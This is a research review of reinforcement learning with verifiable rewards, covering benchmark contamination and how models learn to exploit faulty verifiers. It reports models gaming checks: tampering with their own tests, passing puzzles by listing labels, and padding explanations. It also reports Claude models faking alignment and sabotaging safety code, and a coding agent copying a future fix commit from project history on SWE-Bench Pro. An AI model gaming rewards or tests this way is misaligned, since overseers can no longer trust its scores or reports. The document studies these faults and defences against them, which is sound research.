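In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on copies of a single question, with 1,024 attempts at every step. The question is about the pressure of wind on a sail, and its correct answer is the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7. The stored answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong.

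Before training, the model answered 12.7 in 57.8 per cent of attempts and 12.8, the stored answer, in only 6.3 per cent. Within 100 training steps, or about 100,000 attempts, the share of attempts that gave the stored answer approached 100 per cent, even though 12.7 is more accurate. The model had learned this preference from the verifier's verdicts. Training with a reward of 1 or 0 can therefore teach a model information about an individual question if the model gets enough attempts.

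Wang and colleagues' experiments also show why a large rise in a benchmark score need not come from training on its questions. Training on a different single question raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, the same score it reached after training on a set of 1,209 questions that included this one. Average scores on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6 to 35.7 with one question and to 35.9 with the full set. Nearly every question that Wang and colleagues tried raised the MATH-500 score by 30 points or more. The exceptions were questions so hard that the model rarely got a reward. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports gains in physics, chemistry and biology from training on one well-chosen mathematics question.

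A single question can't contain enough mathematics to explain a gain of almost 38 points. The model must already have had most of what it needed, and training made it more likely to use it. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement, with one question or with many, to correcting the format of the model's answers. When they trained the model with no reward for its answers, only a term that encourages more varied output, its MATH-500 score still rose by 27.4 points.

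The model's reasoning on the sail question turned into a mixture of correct calculation and gibberish in several languages, but only after about 1,400 steps, or 1.4 million attempts. Its reasoning on test questions stayed readable and its test scores stayed high, so a developer who looked only at those scores would not have noticed that the model had overfitted its training question.

### Rewards that carry no information

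Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score even when the rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about any answer, so none of the 21.4 points can have come from learning answers through the reward.

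Shao and colleagues also tried several rewards between these two extremes:

| What the reward depended on | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
| Correct answer, with a single training question | 26.0 |
| Agreement with an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Required answer format only | 13.8 |

Rewards based on the model's majority answer need no stored answers, which also makes them usable on test questions in test-time reinforcement learning.

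The clipping rule in GRPO helps explain how random rewards can change a model in a consistent direction. Random rewards push a token's probability up as often as down, and without clipping these pushes should cancel. The rule blocks upward pushes once the new probability exceeds, say, 1.2 times the old one, and downward pushes once it falls below 0.8 times the old one. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the rule never blocks an upward push. Its lower limit is 0.68, so the rule can still block downward pushes, and on balance the token becomes more likely. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both within reach, so the two effects roughly cancel.

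Random rewards therefore strengthen what the model was already likely to do, and whether that helps depends on the model's habits. Shao and colleagues point to Qwen2.5-Math's habit of writing code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The share of its responses with such code rose from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent under spurious rewards. Models without a useful habit, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, often gained nothing.

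Part of the gain may also come from an unfairly low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who criticised the baselines in several reinforcement learning papers, argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the standard formatting for a conversation, sharply lowered the scores of untrained Qwen base models. Training with correct or spurious rewards mostly returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the score it already reached without the template. The 23-point gain on HeadQA that Chen and colleagues report for their 7B model may be inflated in a similar way, because the untrained 7B model scored lower than the 3B model.

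### Did the model already know the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected another cause, that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500 before reinforcement learning began. To check, they gave models the beginning of each question and counted how often the models' continuation matched the rest exactly. The table shows the results when the models saw the first 60 per cent of each question.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
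|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen models could complete questions from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 questions a year, but none from the 2025 AIME or from LiveMathBench, another new set. If they were simply good at guessing how mathematics questions end, they would have completed questions from the new sets too. Given only the first 40 per cent of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest in 39.2 per cent of cases. The test is less informative when it shows more of each question, because the last few words are often predictable. Given 80 per cent, even Llama completed 17.8 per cent of MATH-500.

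Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of the MATH-500 questions when it saw only the first 60 per cent of each question, against 2.4 per cent for Llama. This is strong evidence that Qwen had seen the questions. It doesn't prove that Qwen had memorised the answers, because a model that recalls the rest of a question can then solve it in the ordinary way. The result also doesn't show how much of Qwen's score on these questions depends on having seen them.

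Tu and colleagues repeated the probe on more models, giving each model 80 per cent of each question and counting correct answers. Three Qwen models, including one from the later Qwen3 series, correctly answered 58 to 60 per cent of MATH-500 questions but at most 3.3 per cent of AIME 2025 questions. AIME is much harder than MATH-500, so part of that drop would occur without contamination. As a control, they ran the probe on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, where the Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama.

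The probe tests for question text that a model learned during pretraining. GRPO updates the model on its own responses and not on the prompt text, so the probe would probably miss questions used only in RLVR, and finding those requires other detectors.

### Training on questions nobody had seen

To separate memory from mathematical ability, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems at random, so that no model could have met them before. They called the result RandomCalculation. One of its five-step problems is

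45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²,

which equals about 8,586.0004. Models almost never match such answers exactly, so Wu and colleagues used a graded reward instead of 1 or 0:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8,586 to the problem above gets about 0.9998, while 8,590 gets just under 0.5.

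In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on 700 problems and its reward was tracked on 300 others, first using five-step problems and then, in a separate run, ten-step problems. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts it had made before this training. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small, unreliable gains on the five-step problems, and these faded on the ten-step ones. Inverted rewards, which give higher scores to worse answers, quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct also improved only with correct rewards, but it never beat the best of its 16 attempts from before training.

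Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main reason random rewards work on MATH-500. They argue that if strong mathematical ability were the reason, random rewards should also have worked on new problems. They add that the model's responses to MATH-500 changed less during training than its responses to RandomCalculation, as one would expect if training mostly made it repeat solutions it had already memorized.

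The experiment shows that random rewards don't improve arithmetic. It is less conclusive about MATH-500, because the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in more than their novelty. Long decimal arithmetic leaves little room for strategies such as setting up the right equation, and its reward was graded instead of binary. Reasoning in code could help on competition problems but be nearly useless for arithmetic. A fairer comparison would use new problems written in the style of MATH-500.

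Later work has not settled the dispute. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RLVR and right afterwards, which assumes much of what the paper sets out to show. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) studies random rewards using training data that its authors believe Qwen2.5-Math had never seen, and argues that clipping mainly changes how varied the model's output is. Even if the training questions were new to the model, it could still remember the test questions.

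Contamination also complicates the results of Chen and colleagues. If Qwen2.5 had already memorized many MATH test questions, both of their copies could recall them, and further training on the test would add little. They reply that RLVR raised scores well above the untrained baseline, but random rewards have also produced gains, so such a rise doesn't rule out memorization. Their check with Llama-3-8B is a better answer. Llama models reproduce few MATH-500 questions, and the Llama-3-8B Oracle still led on MATH by only 0.07 points.

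Contamination can be hard to notice from scores, as a recent case involving Soofi S, an open German and English model built by a German research consortium, shows. Its technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026), excludes GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, from the average scores. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the reason given in a July 2026 revision of the report is that the pretraining data contained reworded GPQA test questions, in English and in German translation, including some from the benchmark's hardest subset, GPQA Diamond. The team had meant to include only rewritten training questions from 25 benchmarks, but the platform that hosts GPQA labels the benchmark's entire test set "train".

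The model's score on the affected tasks rose from 32.3 to 43.4 during training, and the rise looked no different from its progress on other tests. Outsiders found the test questions by reading the published training data. The questions had contaminated the training text, but no verifier rewarded the model for answering them. The 11-point rise also doesn't measure how much the questions helped, because nobody knows what the score would have been without them.

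### Reported scores under one protocol

Even without test questions in training, published RLVR results can overstate a model's performance. Tu and colleagues re-evaluated seven trained models with the same prompts, verifier and output limits, averaging 32 single attempts per question. Of the 14 published scores they checked, eight were higher than the new ones and six were lower, and the published scores were about 2 points higher on average. The largest difference was on AIME 2024, where Open-RS3-1.5B fell from a reported 46.7 per cent to 30.9. On AMC 2023, a different competition set, another model scored 6.4 points higher than its developers had reported.

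On a 30-question test, one question is worth 3.3 points, and Tu and colleagues found that the random seed and sampling settings alone can move AIME scores by 3 to 5 points. Their table contains no untrained models, so it can't show how much of the improvement from RLVR would disappear under equal conditions. It does show that differences in how developers run a benchmark can easily be larger than the whole effect Chen and colleagues measured.

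### How large is the effect?

Training on the test split instead of the training split added at most about 1 point for Qwen2.5 3B and 7B and Llama-3-8B, at around 25 attempts per question. This estimate covers mathematics, medicine, logic and questions about several documents, but not programming or agent tasks. On the hardest mathematics questions, the extra gain for the 7B model may have been closer to 9 points, but the 3B results don't support this.

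None of these experiments trained a model on hundreds of attempts at each of a few hundred questions, which is the case that matters most for a small benchmark. The sail question shows that such training could raise the score a lot. A rough ceiling on the score is the share of questions for which the model produces the stored answer at least once during training. For a multiple-choice test, that share could be close to 100 per cent.

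For Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, the larger problem is what the model knew before reinforcement learning. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21 points without teaching it any answers. The gain came from some mixture of better formatting, stronger habits and recalled questions, and researchers have not been able to separate these effects. Even if a developer trains this model on entirely different questions, a 20-point gain on MATH-500 may not reflect new mathematical ability.

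## How does a model learn to exploit a faulty verifier?

Every accepted attempt in a group gets the same advantage, so training reinforces false positives along with correct solutions. The model can learn to exploit the verifier without understanding it or intending to cheat, if it happens to produce a type of wrong attempt that passes more reliably than its other attempts.

An idealised example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose that honest attempts pass 30 per cent of the time, always because they are correct. An exploit, which always passes and is never correct, makes up 1 per cent of rollouts. Each training step multiplies the exploit's odds (its share of rollouts divided by the share of honest attempts) by e^0.7, or about 2. The exponent is the difference between the two pass rates, 1 − 0.3, with a step size of 1. After t steps, the odds are

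(0.01/0.99) × e^(0.7t).

| Step | Exploit's share of rollouts | Average reward | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.31 | 30% |
| 4 | 14% | 0.40 | 26% |
| 7 | 58% | 0.70 | 13% |
| 10 | 92% | 0.94 | 2% |

By the seventh step, more than half of all rollouts use the exploit. A developer watching only the reward would think training was going very well.

Making the exploit rarer at the start gives little protection. If it began at 0.01 per cent of rollouts, it would still reach half of them by step 14. The honest pass rate matters more. If honest attempts passed 90 per cent of the time, the exponent would be only 0.1, and the exploit would take 46 steps to reach half of rollouts from the original starting rate. Exploits therefore spread fastest on tasks that the model can't yet do.

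The example holds the honest pass rate at 30 per cent, but RLVR is supposed to raise it. Suppose instead that each step makes every accepted attempt more likely by the same factor relative to the rejected ones. Correct solutions start at 29.7 per cent of rollouts and exploits at 1 per cent, and they keep that ratio of about 30 to 1 as the rejected attempts disappear. The model ends up correct about 97 per cent of the time, with the same faulty verifier and the same starting point. The outcome depends on whether training spreads the exploit or correct solutions more easily.

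### When does reward rise while accuracy falls?

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition. Let p be the share of attempts that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. If the verifier never rejects a correct attempt, true accuracy is p(1 − q). Writing p′ and q′ for the rates at which p and q change during training, accuracy falls whenever

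p × q′ > (1 − q) × p′.

The left side is the accuracy lost as wrong attempts make up a larger share of accepted attempts. The right side is the accuracy gained because the verifier accepts more attempts. In the first version of the example, p rises from 31 to 70 per cent over seven steps, but q rises from 3 to 82 per cent, so the loss far exceeds the gain. In the second version, q stays constant, so only the gain remains.

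Two forces determine whether q grows. Moya and colleagues call the first hack bias. Wrong accepted attempts influence the update in proportion to their share of all accepted attempts, so the pull towards them tends to strengthen as they become more common. The second, leakage, depends on what the model learns from its correct attempts. The changes that favour correct attempts over rejected ones may favour the exploit even more, which adds to the hack bias. If they favour it less, they can outweigh the bias. Both forces change as the model changes, so accuracy can rise for part of a run and fall later. The derivation assumes infinitely small training steps and no sampling noise, but Moya and colleagues also trained a language model whose reward rose while its correctness fell.

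### Exploits that emerged in training

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes the cars of several trains, labels every train as eastbound or westbound, and asks for a general rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checks whether the model's rule gives the correct labels for those same trains. A response that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes, although it contains no general rule and couldn't classify any other train.

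Helff and colleagues identified such responses by renaming the trains and cars and checking each response again on the renamed puzzle. A list of names fails this second check because, unlike a real rule, it depends on the original names. GPT-5 nano had passed by listing labels on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles, while the larger GPT-5 had done so on only one. Over 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 mini did so zero times at the lowest reasoning setting, 32 times at the middle one and more than 80 times at the highest.

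Helff and colleagues believe that some of the models were trained without RLVR, and none of those took the shortcut. This is weak evidence that RLVR caused it, because the models differ in many other ways and OpenAI doesn't publish how it trained its own. Two of the three OLMo models never took the shortcut either, although they did have RLVR. But OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same training as OLMo-3 32B followed by more RLVR, took it 13 times, while OLMo-3 32B never did.

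A training experiment by Helff and colleagues gives better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-weight OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with the verifier that renames the trains, and scored both copies with both verifiers on a scale up to 10. In the run with the original verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original verifier's score then kept climbing while the renaming verifier's score levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points by the end. In the run with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero. Each verifier had only one run, but the runs differed only in the verifier used. New puzzles would not have exposed this gap unless a different verifier had marked them.

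*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies a cruder fault, in which the model can edit its own test. The task is an arithmetic game of combining given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it earns a reward whenever the test passes. A separate check, which is never used in training, compares the solution with the original problem.

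Of the eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, six got better at the game without ever using the loophole, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit it. Khalifa and colleagues then added a commonly used preparatory stage, in which models imitate solutions written by a stronger model, here OpenAI's o4-mini. They kept the 15,599 solutions that passed the test. About 1.2 per cent of these, fewer than 200, had passed by tampering.

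After this stage the models still almost never tampered, but reinforcement learning quickly brought out the behaviour. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, which had ignored the loophole before, reached tampering rates of 80 to 90 per cent in training and over 96 per cent in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero even though it had imitated the same solutions. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the tampered solutions before the imitation stage, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly tampered and solved about 78 per cent of the problems, so a few bad examples had evidently been enough to start the exploit.

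The behaviour also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, a monitoring model flagged 4 per cent of the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's passing solutions as reward hacking, and 41 per cent after both stages of training. The trained models had mostly overridden the test in the arithmetic game, but on HumanEval they fitted their code to the test cases they could see. The increase is large, though the exact rates are uncertain because the monitor's labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human ones.

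A model that learns to hack its reward may go on to do worse things than game tests. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), as described by Khalifa and colleagues, Claude models learned to hack coding tasks. In unrelated settings, the same models later faked agreement with their trainers' goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety work. Because the researchers had first given the models knowledge of specific hacks, the result shows that learning to hack can lead to such behaviour, but not how often this would happen in ordinary RLVR.

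A model can exploit a verifier without tampering with it or giving an obviously empty answer. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model to explain the decisions of programs that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each decision depends on ten features of the situation, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered to a decision and give every explanation an exact score. They trained with this score and with several degraded versions of it, for 150 steps each.

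One degraded verifier checked only whether the features the model cited were enough to settle the decision. Citing extra features never lowered the verifier's score, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight features when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average. In ten further runs with other models and settings, training with this verifier always did worse than training with the exact one, but the gap varied widely and was clearly larger than chance in only seven.

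Another degraded verifier checked only whether the model stated the right decision. The model almost always did, so all the rollouts in a group often got the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Its true score fell slightly, to 0.714, but it never learned to pad. A verifier that couldn't distinguish between some related features did no visible harm, since it still usually ranked better explanations above worse ones.

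### Leaky tests that did little harm

Faults that nobody planted can be much less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied MBPP, a set of simple Python problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 problems, some with the original tests (about three per problem) and others with a stricter set (about 105 per problem). Each condition had five runs of 400 steps.

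The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, so a developer who reported the training reward as a benchmark score would have overstated the model's ability by about 8 points. Yet training on the faulty tests did no measurable harm. On held-out problems marked with the stricter tests, the models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference.

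Zhang then examined all 2,821 rewarded attempts that failed the stricter tests. Just under half, 47.57 per cent, were programs with real bugs, and most of the others only looked wrong because of quirks in the tests. The false-positive rate stayed level from the first steps, even when Zhang doubled the length of training. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, and in the largest category all 55 wrong programs were different. The model seems to have made ordinary mistakes that sometimes passed the tests by chance, rather than learned to exploit them. Two other model families gave broadly similar results. All the models were small, however, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or much longer training.

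### Are noisy verifiers tolerable?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also used MBPP, but they added the errors themselves. Each time a question came up, they reversed all the verdicts for its group of rollouts with a fixed probability. When they reversed up to 20 per cent of the groups, Qwen3 8B's average score on validation problems stayed within 1 point of its score when trained without errors. At 30 per cent it was about 2 points lower. There were only 90 validation problems, and the 95 per cent interval for the difference at the 20 per cent error rate runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

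The arithmetic of GRPO explains why these errors do so little damage. Reversing all the verdicts in a group turns each advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability ε, the average advantage is

(1 − ε)A − εA = (1 − 2ε)A.

If the verifier makes random errors 20 per cent of the time, training still pushes in the right direction on average, at 60 per cent of its normal strength. Clipping and formatting penalties complicate this a little. Training doesn't consistently reward any particular wrong attempt, because one that passes once will probably fail the next time.

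The paper's title is broader than its results. At a 10 per cent error rate, reversing verdicts for individual rollouts lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4, while reversing them for whole groups lowered it only to 89.1. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that judged the code. The best score was 87.1 with a judge of 30 billion weights, but only 70.4 with one of 4 billion. With the smaller judge, the true score fell later in training while the judge's reward kept rising. Exploitation would produce this pattern, but they had only one run with each judge and didn't establish that the model was exploiting the smaller one. They also acknowledge that their random errors don't represent a verifier with permanent blind spots.

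Egashira and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately gave a verifier such blind spots on simple arithmetic tasks. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), reports the main figures. With an error-free verifier, the trained model solved 85.6 per cent of tasks in one attempt. When the verifier wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python", the figure fell to 0.6 per cent. When it wrongly accepted answers that began with "Certainly", the figure levelled off at 64.3 per cent. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

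Gupta and Joshi report that the damage tracked the trigger's advantage over other attempts multiplied by how often the model produced the trigger at the start. This agrees with the idealised example, in which an exploit that passes half the time becomes less common once honest attempts pass more often than that. Egashira and colleagues warn that the verifier's overall error rate doesn't predict the outcome. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that what matters most is whether the model can learn to trigger the error, which it can't do if the error is random.

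This distinction explains most of the disagreement but not Zhang's result. A wrong program that passes MBPP's weak tests once will pass them every time, so the tests' errors aren't random, yet the models didn't learn to exploit them.

### Does it matter how many tasks share an error?

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest that whether a model learns to exploit a faulty verifier depends on how many tasks the verifier accepts the same wrong answer for. Suppose a verifier wrongly accepts 51 as the answer to 7 × 8 but to no other multiplication problem. Training on 7 × 8 makes 51 more likely. But the model uses the same weights for every problem, so when the verifier rejects 51 on a different one, training makes 51 less likely on all of them, including 7 × 8. If the verifier accepts 51 for every problem, no rejections counteract the increase.

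Li and colleagues tested this with a tiny model that multiplies single-digit numbers. There were 64 problems and 100 possible answers, few enough to calculate the probability of every answer exactly. The verifier accepted one wrong answer for each problem, so its error rate stayed the same, and they varied only how many problems shared that wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, 12.8 per cent of accepted answers were wrong on average. Afterwards, the figure was 2.5 per cent when each wrong answer was accepted for only one problem, and 16.0 per cent when the same wrong answer was accepted for all 64. True accuracy was 97.4 per cent in the first case and 84.0 per cent in the second. When each problem had its own parameters, sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference.

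The 16.0 per cent average is unstable because the ten runs behind it ranged from 2 to 56 per cent. Their median, 11 per cent, was below the starting value. With training steps three times as large, the universal error grew strongly in all ten runs. With still larger steps, even errors confined to one problem grew. Errors shared across problems were consistently more persistent, but sharing alone didn't determine whether an error spread.

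The table sorts the other experiments by whether one trick would work on most tasks. The researchers didn't measure this directly, so the middle column is a judgement based on how each verifier worked.

| Experiment | Does one trick work on most tasks? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues, random reversals | No | About 2 points lost at 30% errors |
| Zhang, weak unit tests | Probably rarely | Reward inflated, but no measurable loss on held-out problems |
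| Egashira and colleagues, accepted words | Yes | Plateau or collapse, depending on the word |
| Helff and colleagues, lists of labels | Yes | True score stalled while reward rose |
| Arunkumar and colleagues, padded explanations | Yes | True score fell while reward rose |
| Khalifa and colleagues, editable tests | Yes | Most models ignored the exploit until they had imitated examples |

The pattern of results, including Zhang's, fits this explanation, but Li and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis, and the experiments differ in many other ways. Zhang's models may have been too small, or trained too briefly, to discover a trick. The results of Khalifa and colleagues also show that a model may never learn an exploit that works everywhere if it hardly ever tries it. A direct test would plant the same number of errors in two copies of a realistic verifier, as many unrelated mistakes in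 one and as a single trick that works on every task in the other.

### Finding faults before training

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers. Fuzzing runs a program on many automatically generated inputs to find those it handles wrongly. The method creates many altered responses to each task, such as one that mentions the right number but gives a wrong final answer, and checks each response with both the original verifier and a stricter one. Any response that only the original verifier accepts is a possible exploit, which a developer can inspect before training.

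Ray tested verifiers with deliberate bugs. They accepted 83 per cent of the wrong responses in arithmetic, 87 per cent in a task that asks for structured commands to a tool, and 56 per cent in programming. Ray then added checks one at a time to see which helped most. In arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut the false-positive rate from 83 to 23 per cent, and a tighter numerical comparison cut it to zero. In programming, the rate fell from 55 to 26 per cent when the verifier stopped accepting printed text in place of a returned value, and to zero when Ray added hidden tests.

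These results show that fuzzing works on bugs of known types, since Ray wrote both the bugs and the generator used to find them. The stricter verifier can also be wrong, and comparing the two verifiers won't reveal errors they share. Stricter checks can also reject correct answers. When Ray replaced an existing open-source mathematics checker with a stricter one, the measured false positives disappeared, but the share of responses the checker could read fell from 90 to 76 per cent. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based mathematics checkers already err mainly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected way.

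Sampling real responses from the model can complement generated ones. Before training, Zhang took 16 solutions to each problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. This check takes little compute, and it predicted well which problems would reward wrong programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. However, it can't find an exploit that the untrained model never produces. Li and colleagues add that developers should first fix the mistakes the model repeats across tasks. In their multiplication experiments, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points.

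A verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of responses is not enough to predict how it will work as a reward. In a small informal experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was trained on 100 GSM8K questions with three ways of extracting its answer. Taking the last number in the response identified the model's real answer best, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and mistaken answers) of 0.938. Accepting the right number anywhere in the response scored 0.813, and reading only a marked answer field scored 0.473.

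The model trained with the most faithful extractor scored 32 per cent on 50 test questions, compared with 46 and 48 per cent for the models trained with the other two and 46 per cent before training. Each extractor had only one run, and a score on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, so chance could explain the difference. The ranking also changed when the models sampled their test answers at random instead of always using the most likely next token. The experiment is a reason to check a verifier again after training, but not to prefer an inaccurate one.

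### Correcting the reward during training

If a verifier's errors are random, a developer can estimate how often it wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects attempts, then adjust the model's updates to compensate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such corrections improved training under both artificial and real verifier errors. But the two error rates are averages and don't show which accepted attempts are wrong, so a correction based only on them can't identify an exploit.

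When developers know what the exploit looks like, they can penalise it. Khalifa and colleagues reduced the reward whenever a model passed the test by tampering, which brought tampering below 20 per cent while the model continued to improve at the real task. Instructions in the prompt not to touch the test also suppressed tampering, but the stricter wording reduced true performance to zero. Every exploit in this environment changes a file, so comparing the files before and after can detect it, but this check would not catch padded explanations or lists of labels.

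*Right in the Right Way* (2026) tests a more general fix on the same arithmetic game, adding a second reward for responses that resemble a set of demonstrations. Training with the verifier alone soon led to reward hacking. With the added reward, the model almost matched one trained on the true reward and rarely hacked, even though 10 per cent of the demonstrations contained hacks. According to the paper, the method won't always work, because it depends on demonstrations that mostly show the desired behaviour.

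Moya and colleagues prove that some outside information of this kind is necessary. Two situations can have the same verifier and the same model, yet every accepted attempt is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The training algorithm receives identical rewards in both, so the logs of responses, verdicts and gradients look the same. No monitor that uses only these logs can tell the situations apart, and no adjustment based on them is guaranteed to reduce wrong accepted attempts without also reducing correct ones.

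Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted attempts with a check that establishes whether each is really correct. The algorithm uses the audited attempts to estimate which change to the weights would make exploits less likely. It then removes the part of that change that would also make correct attempts less likely. This correction lowers the rate of exploits and raises accuracy as long as it is stronger than the verifier's push towards exploits. In their experiment with a language model, the correction reversed the fall in correctness even though they audited only some of the responses.

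Audits take more work at the start of training, when an exploit is still rare. In the idealised example, exploits make up 3 per cent of accepted attempts before the first step. An audit of 20 random accepted attempts would have about a 48 per cent chance of finding at least one, and an audit of 100 would have a 96 per cent chance. By step 4, exploits make up 36 per cent of accepted attempts, and an audit of ten would almost certainly find one. A developer therefore has to repeat the audits during training, and the auditor must be able to recognise a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts.

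## What has happened when training and reported tests share a grader or an environment?

New questions protect a test against memorised answers, but a model can still score well if training has taught it to satisfy the test's checking programs or to look for the reference solution. Learning to satisfy the checking programs is the milder problem. It appears in instruction-following tests, where the models do meet the requirements being checked. On coding benchmarks, agents have passed new tasks by finding the reference solution.

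### Practised and unpractised instructions

IFEval (2023) was the first benchmark to measure instruction following with a program, according to *LIFT* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same skill. Each of its 541 prompts contains one to three constraints that a program can check. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) counts 25 types of constraint, including answer length, capitalisation and formats such as lists or JSON.

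A developer can easily produce more prompts of this kind by attaching a constraint to any request, then use the checker as the reward. Such a training set, like the one Lambert and colleagues used for *Tülu 3*, can contain no IFEval prompts and still train the model on the kind of constraint that IFEval tests. A high score then shows that the model can follow such constraints in new prompts, but not that it follows precise instructions in general.

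IFBench, the benchmark of 58 unfamiliar constraints that Tu and colleagues cite, tests the more general skill with 300 prompts. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the benchmark, concludes that most models struggle to generalise beyond a small set of constraints.

IFBench is harder than IFEval, so even a model that had practised neither would probably score lower on IFBench. A model's drop from IFEval to IFBench is therefore not a direct measure of overfitting. A fairer measure is how much training on IFEval's constraint types raises each score. The loss, whatever its size, belongs to the transfer gap. It need not involve memorised answers or false positives, because the prompts were new and the checkers correctly accepted the responses.

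IFBench could lose its value in the same way, because its creators also published IFTrain, a training set that uses checking programs as rewards. They report, however, that the benchmark stayed difficult after targeted training. They also acknowledge that many constraints in real requests have no easily checkable answer and that some of their own constraints may seem contrived. *LIFT* adds constraints on content and constraints that apply to only part of a response, whereas those in IFEval and IFBench apply to the whole response. A model could master every constraint type in the two older benchmarks and still fail at the ones *LIFT* adds.

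### A jump over a weekend

In coding benchmarks, training and testing can share a fault in the environment. SWE-bench and its successors use bugs that developers of public software have already fixed, and grade the agent's work with the tests that came with the real fix. SWE-Bench Pro does the same with longer tasks, 731 of which are public and come from 11 projects. Because the bugs are old, their solutions are on GitHub, which hosts these projects. The solutions may also remain in the project history included with the task, which is the runtime leak that one of Barber and Denain's interviewees described.

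*Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* (Adams, Patankar and Martin, 2026) describes such a leak at Poolside, a company that trains coding models. Over one weekend, a reinforcement learning run for its model Laguna M.1 gained 20 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro and reached about 64 per cent, which would have put it first on the leaderboard, above much larger models. The team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the same jump, and found that the agent was searching the project's history for the future commit that fixed the bug. In one case, the agent looked for commits that mentioned a function from the task, found the right one and printed the complete change.

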